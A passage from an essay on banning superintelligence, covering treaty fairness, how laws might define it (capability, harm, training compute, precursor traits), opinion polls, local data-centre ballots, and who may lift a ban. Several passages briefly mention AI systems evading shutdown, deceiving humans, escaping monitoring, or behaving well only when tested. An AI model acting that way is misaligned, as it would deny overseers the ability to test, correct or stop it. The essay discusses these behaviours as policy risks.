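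A similar treaty on AI could be worse. A country that resents its place under the Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw on three months' notice and try to build a bomb, as North Korea did. If a treaty let two states build a superintelligence and forbade everyone else to, the others might never be able to build one, because the first owners could use theirs to stop them. The first owners would also control whatever it invented and, unlike the holders of a nuclear monopoly, could limit who makes scientific discoveries.

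Defenders of a treaty can answer that the institute's draft forbids the United States and China to build a superintelligence along with everybody else, and so resembles the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright. They can add that having no treaty would be even less equal. Scher and his co-authors fear that a private company would win an unrestricted race, and that between one and ten people could then control the most powerful technology ever made. The draft also offers other countries security and access to computing for permitted uses. About 190 states have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite its inequality, many because they preferred a world in which their neighbours had no bomb either.

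These replies are a better defense of the ban than of the council. The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people, and only the Americans can vote their government out. India has more people than either country and would start without a seat. A small council may be acceptable for running a halt, since it has to react quickly and its mistakes would mostly cause delay. But ending the halt would expose everybody to the risk again, so the all-affected principle suggests that it should require much wider approval, perhaps from a majority of states that also contain most of the world's population. That would protect the countries with no seat, but it would also let them delay a safe superintelligence.

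## Can a law define an agent that does not yet exist?

Whoever has the right to forbid superintelligence must still define it precisely enough for developers to know what is illegal and for courts to convict anyone who builds it. The name alone is not enough, because Trump wants American government documents to use it for all AI, and Business Today's *What is ‘super intelligence’?* notes that his administration has yet to define the term. Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* points out that an official report on the risks of superintelligence could now be about ChatGPT or about a machine that nobody has built.

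Legislators have tried to draw the line by a system's capability, by the harm it could do, by the resources that went into training it, and by precursors such as automated AI research. Three cases help to compare these approaches:

- **A leading current model**, of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude.
- **A virus designer**, an imaginary program that designs viral genomes better than any scientist and can do nothing else.
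- **A swarm**, thousands of copies of a modest model that share out work and send each other messages. This is not far-fetched, since over a thousand agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

Few people would call any of these a superintelligence today, though a swarm might become one.

### Capability

The sponsors of the American bill changed their wording between announcing and introducing it. The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September covers any system with abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as any system that could easily be modified to reach that level.

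By 23 September, when Sanders introduced the Senate bill, the word "match" was gone. The sponsors' press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The Associated Press, which received the bill early, also reported "exceeds", and The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* uses "surpasses" for the House version. So the introduced bill almost certainly requires a system to do better than people, but these are all summaries, and a court would go by the statutory text. The sponsors may never have meant "match" to add anything, because a statement from Sanders' office, issued with the original announcement and quoted by Gizmodo, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence".

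The difference matters for products already on sale. Matching people across most tasks is roughly what the industry means by artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which most researchers treat as the stage before superintelligence. OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model on the day the summary appeared, and commentators soon argued over whether it was an AGI. If the law said "match", prosecutors could have argued in court that it was. Customers would also have had reason to worry, because the bill bans acquiring a superintelligence too, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The change from "a broad range" to "most domains" narrows the ban further, since current models already match people at a broad range of written tasks, from translation to programming.

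Even "exceeds" leaves open which people the system has to beat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model outperforms a typical adult in 70 of 100 domains and the best specialists in 10. It exceeds human performance in most domains by the standard of the typical adult, but falls far short by the standard of the specialists. Nick Bostrom's definition, which Business Today quotes, is stricter, requiring a system to "greatly" exceed humans in "virtually all domains". *From AGI to ASI*, a study mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, is stricter still. According to the summary in Radkův poznámkový blok's *Umělá superinteligence*, it says a superintelligence should outperform large groups of experts in almost every important field. Because the reported wording doesn't specify the comparison, Congress could be banning something already on the market or something far more capable than any individual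 genius.

American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, and a developer facing 20 years in prison would surely ask them to. Congress could reduce that risk by naming the tests and the comparison group, but a developer could then evade the law by deliberately keeping a dangerous model weak in enough of the tested subjects. Any test of general ability also misses a system that is brilliant at hacking and persuasion but mediocre at everything else, a system that only designs viruses, and a swarm of copies if a court judges each copy separately.

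The capability test doesn't require an agent, so a program that only answered questions would count if its answers were good enough. An earlier Senate bill, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, has a definition closer to what people fear. As Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes it, a superintelligence must be able to work autonomously for long periods, "match or exceed" humans across most domains, and potentially modify itself to get around human control. The word "match" causes fewer problems there, partly because a system must also meet the other conditions and partly because the bill sets up a testing programme. If the law wrongly classed a company's model as a superintelligence, the company would have to submit it for evaluation, which is a much smaller injustice than a prison sentence.

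### Harm

ControlAI's British draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities, namely the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not depend on how intelligent the system is.

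Of the four approaches, this one stays closest to the reason for having a ban, since under the argument from consent a majority may forbid only grave risks. It also handles the swarm best. If thousands of agents could together defeat the police, it doesn't matter that each one is mediocre. The draft doesn't make clear whether cooperating copies count as one "AI system" or thousands, but another sentence could settle that.

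The definition can also cover weapons with narrow abilities. In 2017 WannaCry, a self-spreading program that did not use AI, locked computers around the world and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. A successor that adapted to defences and disabled police networks might well meet the definition, even if it could not do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter. The ban would also apply to Britain's intelligence services, which might want such a weapon for use abroad.

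A leading current model probably falls outside the British definition. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* reports that, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, current systems cannot yet evade monitoring, pursue long-term plans and resist shutdown well enough to escape control. The virus-designing program also falls outside, because a person would have to make and release the virus. The American bill has a harm test as well as a capability test, and whether it covers the program depends on the exact wording. The press release covers AI with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", which a court might extend to a program that designs the means. The Associated Press article carried by the Los Angeles Times reports that the system must be able to "plan and execute" the destruction, and a design tool can't do either.

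The main weakness of a harm test is proof, because a prosecutor has to show what a machine could do to a government it has not yet attacked. Nobody can safely stage the attack, and Cohen and his co-authors warned that a capable agent may behave well in a test because it has detected that it is being tested. ControlAI's draft partly avoids this problem by also making it a crime to recklessly risk developing a superintelligence. Prosecutors would then have to prove a substantial risk rather than the existence of a finished system.

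ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a proposal by Sobel to let ministers order data centres to shut down in an emergency, gives a shorter definition: systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Autonomy is a useful addition because it excludes tools that only help a human attacker. But a court would find it very hard to decide whether a program could upend international stability.

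### Training resources

Counting the operations used in training avoids nearly all of these arguments. Developers can calculate the number from the size of the model and the amount of data, so they know before they start whether the law applies. The Standard reports that H.R. 10538, the House version of the American bill, sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations and has the new department's secretary adjust it every year. The threshold decides which "advanced" systems the temporary pause covers, but it isn't part of the definition of superintelligence.

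The count is a crude measure of danger. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a model that now looks weak is above the line. The virus designer would probably be below it. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, became the best in the world at its task with less than a thousandth of that much computing. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, objecting that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

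The swarm falls outside the definition because only the operations used in training count towards the threshold. Suppose its model has 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, and took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, that it produces. If 5,000 copies each produce 50 tokens a second all year, they use another 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Even if these counted, the total would stay below the threshold.

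The threshold also becomes outdated as methods steadily improve, which is why Scher and his co-authors restrict research in their draft treaty. If the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor *g* each year, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take 10²⁵ / *g*ᵗ after *t* years. Scher and his co-authors assume a threefold fall each year, so after three years the same capability would take 10²⁵ / 27, or about 3.7 × 10²³, operations.

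*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that, for models from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 5.3. In January 2025, Dario Amodei guessed that the rate had reached a factor of about 4 a year.

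| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after three years | Time until a hundredth of today's operations is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (slow end of Ho's range) | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 7.8 years |
| 3 times (Scher) | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.2 years |
| 4 times (Amodei) | 1.6 × 10²³ | 3.3 years |
| 5.3 times (fast end of Ho's range) | 7 × 10²² | 2.8 years |

After three years, the highest estimate is about 25 times the lowest. This range may understate the uncertainty, because Ho and his colleagues measured how well models predict text, and the computing power needed for dangerous skills may fall at a different rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the gain appears only in very large training runs. If so, a small group working in secret would benefit less than the table suggests.

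Still, threefold progress would change who can reach the threshold. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take nine and a half months to perform 10²⁵ operations, but 11 days to perform 3.7 × 10²³.

The secretary could keep pace by cutting the threshold to a third every year. The law would then reach more and more universities and small companies, most of them building something harmless. Leaving the threshold alone would spare them, but would let through the systems that the pause was meant to stop. The European Union's AI Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but allows exceptions. A model above the threshold is presumed to pose a systemic risk, but its developer can argue otherwise, and the European Commission can designate smaller models that seem dangerous. This makes the rule more accurate, but brings back the disputes that a number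 was supposed to prevent.

### Precursors

Under a precursor rule, nobody has to recognise the finished superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the American bill's forbidden traits include the capacity to automate AI research, "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* also lists evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

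Reason objected that the ban on automating AI research would outlaw systems already in use, and the same objection applies to other traits in the bill. Pluribus, a poker program that beat leading professionals in 2019, was very good at deceiving humans, because bluffing is part of poker. Unless the bill defines deception more narrowly, a plain reading would classify Pluribus as a precursor to superintelligence.

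ControlAI's draft is worded more carefully. Its "human manipulation capability" covers only persuading or deceiving people into actions that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm or endanger the public. It excludes getting people to express an opinion that human rights law protects. This definition doesn't cover a program that plays poker or writes campaign leaflets.

The draft treats hacking more harshly. Deliberately and materially improving a model's ability to break into computer systems counts as facilitating a superintelligence, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The draft expressly rules out good intentions as a defence. A security firm that trained a model, at its clients' request, to find holes in their networks could therefore be committing one of the most serious crimes in British law.

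The draft's longest definition is of automated AI research. It forbids pursuing the objective of having AI systems carry out AI research "to a substantial extent" and with "material autonomy". This research includes choosing hypotheses, designing and training models, and designing the chips they run on. The definition might cover Google's existing use of AI to lay out parts of its AI chips, which it has done for years.

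A system has material autonomy if it shapes the research and no person has specified or approved its plans before each important stage. A company might comply by paying somebody to click "approve" all day. For hacking and the other precursor skills, the draft anticipates this trick and disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". The clause on automated research has no such wording, which is probably an oversight. (The draft also contains several cross-references to the wrong subsections, so it was clearly unfinished.)

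The lists also depend on current theories of how a superintelligence would arise. If somebody found a new learning method that needed neither automated research nor hacking skill until late in training, the rules might not apply until the superintelligence was nearly finished. The home secretary could add new precursors with the approval of both Houses of Parliament, but would first have to hear about the method.

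### The three cases side by side

The table applies the reported American wording for capability, training resources and precursor traits, and the British wording for harm. Where the two countries' precursor rules differ, it gives both.

| Test | Leading current model | Virus designer | Swarm of modest agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Depends which people it must beat | No | No, if each copy counts separately |
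| Harm | Probably not | No | Possibly, if it counts as one system |
| Training resources | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Precursors | Yes | Yes in the US; probably not in the UK | Yes, if it can hack or do AI research |

The virus designer is treated differently under the rules on precursors because the test in British law would be whether the program can develop a weapon independently, with a human playing at most a token part. A tool that needs a biologist's instructions does not meet that test. That seems the better result for a law about artificial agents, provided that other laws control the tool.

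Both bills combine several of these tests. If a system is illegal when it meets *any* test, each new test closes a gap but adds its own mistakes, and at least one test catches the leading current model. Requiring a system to meet *every* test removes most of the mistakes, but the law then misses the swarm, which does not meet the test for training resources. The American bill mostly takes the first approach. The British draft also makes several things criminal, but attaches milder duties to some of the cruder measures. It sets no figure for computing power, and only requires suppliers to keep records and report suspicions. This is sensible, because a rule that often catches the wrong people does less harm if it only requires paperwork.

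### Lasers and cloned babies

Governments have banned things before anyone used them, and two of those bans show what makes a category easy to define. In 1995, states meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons. The US Army had been developing lasers that could blind, and a Chinese company was already offering one for sale, but no army was known to have used one in battle to blind enemy soldiers on a large scale. The protocol forbids the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye with ordinary glasses. It defines blindness as vision worse than 20/200 on an eye test using both eyes, with no prospect of recovery. It also forbids transferring such weapons, but not developing or owning them, so it forbids less than either AI bill would.

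Doctors already knew how to measure blindness, and engineers knew what kind of laser causes it. The drafters could also distinguish blinding weapons from the many useful military lasers by their designers' intent. Range-finders and target markers stayed legal, and the protocol expressly exempts blindness that they cause by accident.

A test of intent works badly for superintelligence because hardly any developer wants a machine that can overthrow the government. The fear is that developers will create one by accident while trying to build something useful, and the laser protocol exempts that sort of accident. The AI bills therefore have to punish recklessness as well as intent, and recklessness is hard to judge when experts disagree about the risk.

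Human reproductive cloning is a closer match, because dozens of countries banned it before anyone had cloned a person, and nobody is known to have done so since. Britain's 1990 law on embryos shows how a definition can fail. It defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation and banned the one cloning technique that legislators had in mind, replacing the nucleus of an embryo cell. In 1996 Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an unfertilised egg. The High Court ruled on 15 November 2001 that the 1990 law did not cover embryos made this way.

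Parliament responded with a law that made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". This wording ignored the laboratory technique. Whatever method somebody invented, a cloned baby still had to grow in a womb, and no legitimate research required that step. (In 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that the 1990 law had covered cloned embryos after all.)

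The United States never passed a national ban on human cloning, although hardly anyone in Congress wanted to permit cloned babies. In July 2001 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would also have outlawed cloning embryos for research. Many senators thought such research might lead to cures, and the Senate never passed the bill. The sponsors of the AI bills run the same risk when they extend a ban to precursors of superintelligence, because people who would readily forbid a superintelligence may want to keep the programs that help discover drugs.

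There is no known step that every builder of a superintelligence must take and other AI developers can skip, as there is in human cloning, where the embryo must be implanted in a womb. A very large training run comes closest at present, but harmless models need one too, and dangerous models may eventually not need one as training comes to require less computing power. Legislators will probably have to revise any definition they choose, perhaps in a hurry. In 2001 Parliament closed the gap in its cloning law 19 days after the High Court's ruling, and nobody had used it in the meantime. Even someone who had started at once would have needed another nine months to produce a baby, whereas a developer whose finished model fell outside the law could start running thousands of copies the same day.

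## What counts as a decision by the public

No electorate has yet voted on whether anyone may build a superintelligence. Campaigners for a ban therefore rely heavily on opinion polls. The closest thing to such a vote is the series of local ballots in 2026 in which Americans restricted data centres, which house the computers companies use to train and run AI.

### What the polls asked

The best-known figure comes from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute, which also launched the Statement on Superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It gave them a short description of "superhuman AI" and asked how development should proceed. Sixty-four percent said that nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody ever should.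 Only 5% wanted it developed "as quickly as possible".

Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the 64% into 30% who said never and 34% who said only after confirmation of safety. So fewer than a third of respondents favoured a prohibition. The 34% wanted something closer to a moratorium, or even a licence, since a regulator could demand the same proof from each developer. In the same survey, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, and about as many supported testing AI the way governments test medicines.

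Hardin quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as describing the result differently: "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Tegmark counted everyone outside the 5% as an opponent, including the roughly 31% who chose neither restrictive answer.

The Sentience Institute, a non-profit that studies attitudes to AI and other nonhuman minds, has asked more directly about bans. For its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) project, it surveyed 3,500 Americans over one round in 2021 and two in 2023. In 2023, 63% supported a ban on artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 70% supported a global ban on developing sentience, the capacity to feel, in AIs.

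Their reasons for supporting it are less clear. In the same surveys, 71% agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect, so some respondents may have wanted to spare the machines from suffering, as Thomas Metzinger does, while others may have feared them. They may also have had different machines in mind, because 10% thought ChatGPT was already sentient.

The table shows how much the answers depend on the choices pollsters offer. It includes two versions of a question from the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank.

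| Pollster and year | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | Agree or disagree with a ban on smarter-than-human AI | 63% agreed |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Several answers, including "never" and "only once safe" | 30% never, 34% only once safe |
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | Slow AI down or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | The same, with more detail in the question | 72% slow down, 15% speed up |
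| Sentience Institute, 2023 | AI is moving too fast, too slowly or at a fine pace | 49% too fast, 2.5% too slowly, 30% fine |

Support for an outright ban was twice as high when respondents could only agree or disagree with a ban as when they could also choose to require proof of safety first. Opinion may have shifted between 2023 and 2025, but probably not enough to explain the gap. People also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them. Sampling error matters much less, because with 2,000 respondents it rarely exceeds about two percentage points.

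All these pollsters tried to find a representative sample, but Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* reports a poll of the site's own readers. Of the 1,787 who responded, 46% wanted to stop AI development immediately. They read a science website and chose to answer a question about the end of human control, so their answers are a poor guide to what other people think.

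The same problem appears in several 2026 surveys about data centres. KCUR's *Kansans fear impacts of data centers despite promise of economic benefits* (2026) reports a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed building data centres in their neighbourhood (48% strongly) and 27% were in favour. HPPR's *Data center backlash set to sway midterm elections* (2026) reports a September survey by the University of Massachusetts Amherst in which 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community and 11% supported one. Support was much lower in the university's survey, but about a quarter of its respondents took neither side, compared with almost none of Gallup's.

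A person can support a ban without caring much about it. Very few Americans mentioned AI in 2025 when Gallup asked its regular open question about the country's most important problem. By the midterms the issue mattered more. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But the exit poll's question, unlike Gallup's, named the issue. It also combined AI with data centres, so a voter who was angry about an electricity bill would have given the same answer as one who feared extinction.

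### Dozens of towns vote on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other trackers, using different definitions, counted as many as 45. The latest tally for the year from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, was 46 limits and one result in the industry's favour as of 13 November (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

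The industry then won two more votes, bringing the tally to 46 out of 49. *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026) reports that on 1 December voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre. Residents had petitioned for votes on two ordinances, one for each part of the financing. They were not voting directly on whether to build the centre, and construction had already begun. Hollis, in Maine, was due to vote on a 180-day moratorium on 8 December, and Mandan, in North Dakota, on a ban on large data centres a week later.

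The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) exaggerates in its headline, since the votes were local and many of the measures only set limits. These five, not all from November, show the range:

| Place | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monterey Park, California | Permanent ban | 88% in favour |
| Hubbard, Ohio | Outright ban | 77% in favour |
| Ottawa, Kansas | Ten-year ban on data centres above 25 megawatts | 72% in favour |
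| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Voters must approve large tax-funded development districts | 66% in favour |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Public hearings before large industrial projects | About 75% against |

The Monterey Park figure comes from a list of campaign successes in FXBG Advance's *AI Data Centers*, and the Port Washington figure comes from Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

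Most voters had local reasons. According to HPPR, opponents' complaints included energy costs, pollution, water use, noise and lost farmland. An organiser who knocked on doors in northern Florida says in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) that people almost always brought up their utility bills. In FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), Keith Durkin of Ohio Northern University says worries about electricity bills and the grid were equally strong in Ohio's cities, suburbs and farming communities.

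The local votes probably do reflect some wider distrust of AI itself. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* describes an exit poll in which most voters thought AI did more harm than good. Those voters opposed having a data centre in their community, while voters who expected AI to help society were more open to one. But we can't tell from the local votes how many people would ban superintelligence if it used no local water and didn't raise their bills.

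The measures would also do little to stop such an agent from being built. Jessica Christopher, who wrote Ottawa's ordinance, suggested putting a 25-megawatt centre in her town and more of the same size in the towns down the road. "Spread it around," she says in O'Shea Becker's article *Citizen-led effort ends in landslide win for Ottawa hyperscale data center ban*. That would be fairer to Ottawa, but the total amount of computing would be the same.

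Even one centre within the limit could train a powerful model. If an Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 25 megawatts can run nearly 17,000 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, they would perform 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the House version of the American bill, in about 17 days. A data centre can also have nothing to do with AI. WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026) notes that most of the work in existing centres is ordinary cloud computing, although AI is the main reason for building new ones.

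The votes are better evidence on another question, whether ordinary people will forbid something before anyone builds it. Many plainly will, including people who were offered jobs and tax revenue for allowing it. Christopher, a Republican, campaigned alongside a Democrat. But refusing a building that can go to the next county is easier than refusing a technology altogether, because voters who refuse the building lose none of the technology's benefits.

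Californians might have voted on an AI initiative in November. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and OpenAI filed rival initiatives on children's use of chatbots, merged them in January 2026, and later withdrew the joint measure and turned to the legislature. The measure would have regulated products for minors but would not have forbidden anyone to build a kind of AI. The episode shows a weakness of initiatives as a way for the public to decide, because sponsors in California can withdraw one until it qualifies for the ballot. They can therefore use the threat of a vote to bargain and then settle with each other.

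### Four ways to ask

The argument from consent needs a fair collective procedure to stand in for everybody's individual agreement. People who bear the risk should be able to take part, they should know roughly what they are accepting or refusing, and the result should settle something. No common procedure does well on all three:

| Procedure | Who takes part | What they hear first | Does the result bind? |
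|---|---|---|---|
| Poll | A sample | Usually a sentence or two | No |
| Referendum | Every voter who wants to | Whatever the campaigns tell them | Often |
| Act of a legislature | Elected representatives | Hearings, advice and debate | Yes |
| Citizens' assembly | A few dozen or a few hundred people, chosen by lot | Days of evidence from several sides | Rarely |

A poll is the weakest evidence of consent, because respondents know that their answers decide nothing. Jason Brennan's point that voters have little reason to study an issue applies even more strongly to them. When the Future of Life Institute asked survey respondents who should determine the path of advanced AI, "International scientific organizations" came first and national government agencies a very close second. Leaving the decision to scientists resembles Robert Dahl's guardianship, which campaigners for a popular veto might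 not welcome.

A referendum gives each voter an equal say, but the voters don't write the question. In Harwood, the organiser Michael Swartz gathered more than twice the signatures he needed and then lost badly, after the mayor and the local chamber of commerce had urged people to vote no. The Straits Times' *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour* quotes him on the town's ballot wording: "even I would've voted no". A fair question about superintelligence would be even harder to write, because it would have to mention both extinction and cures.

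Voters can also decide only the questions that reach the ballot. Under a Kansas law, if enough residents sign a petition for an ordinance, the city must either adopt it or hold an election. O'Shea Becker explains in *Can Kansas voters block data centers?* that the law covers ordinances that are mainly "legislative", which set a policy, but not "administrative" ones, which direct how officials carry out an existing policy. Ottawa's commissioners, on a lawyer's advice, called the data-centre petition administrative and took no action. Residents sued, and in October a judge put the question on the ballot. A ban on AI would probably lead to the same kind of dispute in court, especially in a state or city whose power to regulate AI is already in doubt.

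Unlike voters in a yes-or-no ballot, legislators can question witnesses, drop a definition so broad that it covers poker programs, and trade one clause for another. But voters elect them on many issues at once, so a Democrat who won a seat in November because of electricity prices has no clear mandate on superintelligence, whatever the party's leaders say. A legislator who wanted a clear mandate could put the question to the voters first.

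Citizens' assemblies try to find out what people would think if they had time to learn about an issue. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss AI chatbots online. The participants read balanced briefing material, talked in small groups, questioned experts, and answered the same questionnaire before and after. They tended to be more positive about AI afterwards. Most were willing to let chatbots behave in a humanlike way or use past conversations, as long as users knew.

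Meta sells AI products and helped to run the exercise, and the agenda did not include superintelligence. So the result shows that discussion can change people's views of AI, but not which way it would move them on a ban. Discussion can also make people more hostile to a technology. During Britain's public debate on genetically modified crops in 2003, 77 people met in small groups, spent two weeks learning about the subject, and met again. They became more willing to believe in some benefits, such as medical ones, but their worries about the risks grew.

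Assemblies are also good at drawing distinctions. In 2019 two citizens' juries in Coventry and Manchester, each with 18 members, considered whether AI systems should be as accurate as possible or able to explain their decisions. The jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes, but gave explanations at least as much weight in recruitment and criminal justice. A jury on advanced AI might similarly forbid one kind of agent and permit another. However, 36 jurors can't consent to a risk on behalf of 67 million other people who didn't choose them.

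Ireland combined these procedures when it changed its abortion law. An assembly of 99 citizens heard evidence over several months in 2016 and 2017 and recommended much wider access. A parliamentary committee examined its proposals, 66.4% of voters then approved a constitutional change in a referendum, and parliament passed the detailed law. A decision on superintelligence reached in this way would be much better evidence of consent than any poll. It would also take two or three years, and AI companies would have to stop and wait for it.

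### What "strong public buy-in" could mean

Any law based on the Statement on Superintelligence would have to define its second condition, "strong public buy-in", in terms officials could check. If a poll were enough, whoever wrote the question could decide the outcome. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, a few words of extra detail nearly doubled support for speeding up AI. A referendum would be a better test, perhaps after a citizens' assembly had studied the evidence.

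"Strong" suggests more than a bare majority. Making a ban harder to lift than to impose has some justification, because the public might be unable to reverse a mistaken decision to build. But it also gives power to a minority. If a ban passes with 51% of the vote and lifting it takes 60%, just over 40% of voters could keep it in force indefinitely, even if the system was safe and people were dying of diseases it could cure.

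The Future of Life Institute's own poll suggests that a high threshold for lifting a ban would be hard to meet. In the poll, 30% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. If voters held the same views, and proof of safety convinced everyone else, support for lifting the ban would reach 70%. That would narrowly satisfy a two-thirds rule but not a three-quarters rule, which Palau set for lifting its constitutional ban on nuclear weapons. Under a three-quarters rule, the moratorium would in effect be permanent, although some of the 30% might change their minds once there was a real machine to discuss.

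### Who may lift a ban

The simplest rule is that whoever imposed a ban may repeal it, as a legislature can with an ordinary law. Twelve of Ohio's November measures are harder to undo because they put bans on very large data centres into city charters, which only voters can amend. Industry representatives told WVXU that they hope to work with those towns to remove the bans, but they will have to persuade the residents as well as the councils.

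Kansas goes further by setting a date. Four cities there, Americus, El Dorado, Emporia and Ottawa, approved temporary bans in November, according to HPPR's *Kansas livestock producers, Leavenworth County join movement to restrict data center development* (2026). The New Republic describes one Kansas measure that bans, for ten years, data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Only a public vote can reverse it. Ottawa's ordinance is similar. Voters may repeal or amend it at any time, but the city commission must wait ten years.

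This arrangement stops a council from quietly cancelling what voters have just decided, perhaps under pressure from a developer. If a ban on superintelligence turned out to cover a harmless and useful system, however, legislators could not correct the wording without holding another vote. A national law could let them narrow or tighten the ban's details while reserving repeal to the voters, but courts would then have to decide when an amendment amounted to a repeal.

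People who were children when a ban passed, or not yet born, had no say in it. Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation had the right to bind the next. In a letter to James Madison in 1789, he calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults then alive would be dead within about 19 years. He concluded that every law should lapse after 19 years, and that to enforce it for longer was "an act of force, and not of right". He did not think it was enough that the next generation could repeal the laws it disliked. Repeal takes effort, he argued, and factions and private interests get in the way, so a law that people can repeal is still a greater burden than one that ends by itself.

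Madison objected that laws which kept expiring would leave everyone uncertain about their rights, and that later generations also benefit from some of what earlier ones decide. If a later generation leaves a law alone, he thought, we can usually take that as consent. This seems right for most laws. But Jefferson's argument is strong against a ban that only a large majority can lift, because such a ban may last long after most people stop wanting it. His argument is even stronger against building a superintelligence that nobody can control, because no later generation could undo that decision. A ban that lapses every ten years or so unless it is renewed would satisfy Jefferson, though it would also give the companies a date to prepare for.

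In November 2005, 55.7% of Swiss voters, with a majority in every canton, approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops commercially. Research could continue, and the government paid for a national programme to study the risks and benefits. In 2012 the programme reported that the crops posed no greater danger to health or the environment than ordinary ones. A few months later, Parliament extended the moratorium anyway. It has now done so five times, most recently in 2025, and the ban will last until at least the end of 2030.

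The Swiss case partly supports Nick Bostrom's fear that a moratorium which starts as a popular cause will become permanent. It also shows that one of the Statement's two conditions can be met without the other, since scientists were reassured but the public was not. Many Swiss farmers liked being able to sell their produce as free of genetic modification, and laboratory results were unlikely to change that. The Swiss have lost very little, since they can buy food from anywhere, but people would lose far more from a similar stalemate over superintelligence if the cures turned out to be real.

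Still, nobody tricked Swiss voters into a permanent ban. Members of parliament had to defend each extension, and any 50,000 citizens could have forced a referendum on it, though no such referendum has taken place. The government has meanwhile proposed a separate licensing law for crops bred with newer gene-editing methods, which would keep the ban on the other crops it now covers.

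## What popular votes against nuclear weapons achieved

The Swiss voted twice on whether their country could have an atomic bomb, more than forty years before they stopped farmers growing genetically modified crops. Their government had been studying the possibility since 1945. In July 1958 the Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, declared that the army needed the most effective weapons, including nuclear weapons, to protect the country's neutrality. Peace campaigners had founded an opposition movement that May, and they soon collected enough signatures to force a national vote on a ban.

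### Switzerland turns down a veto

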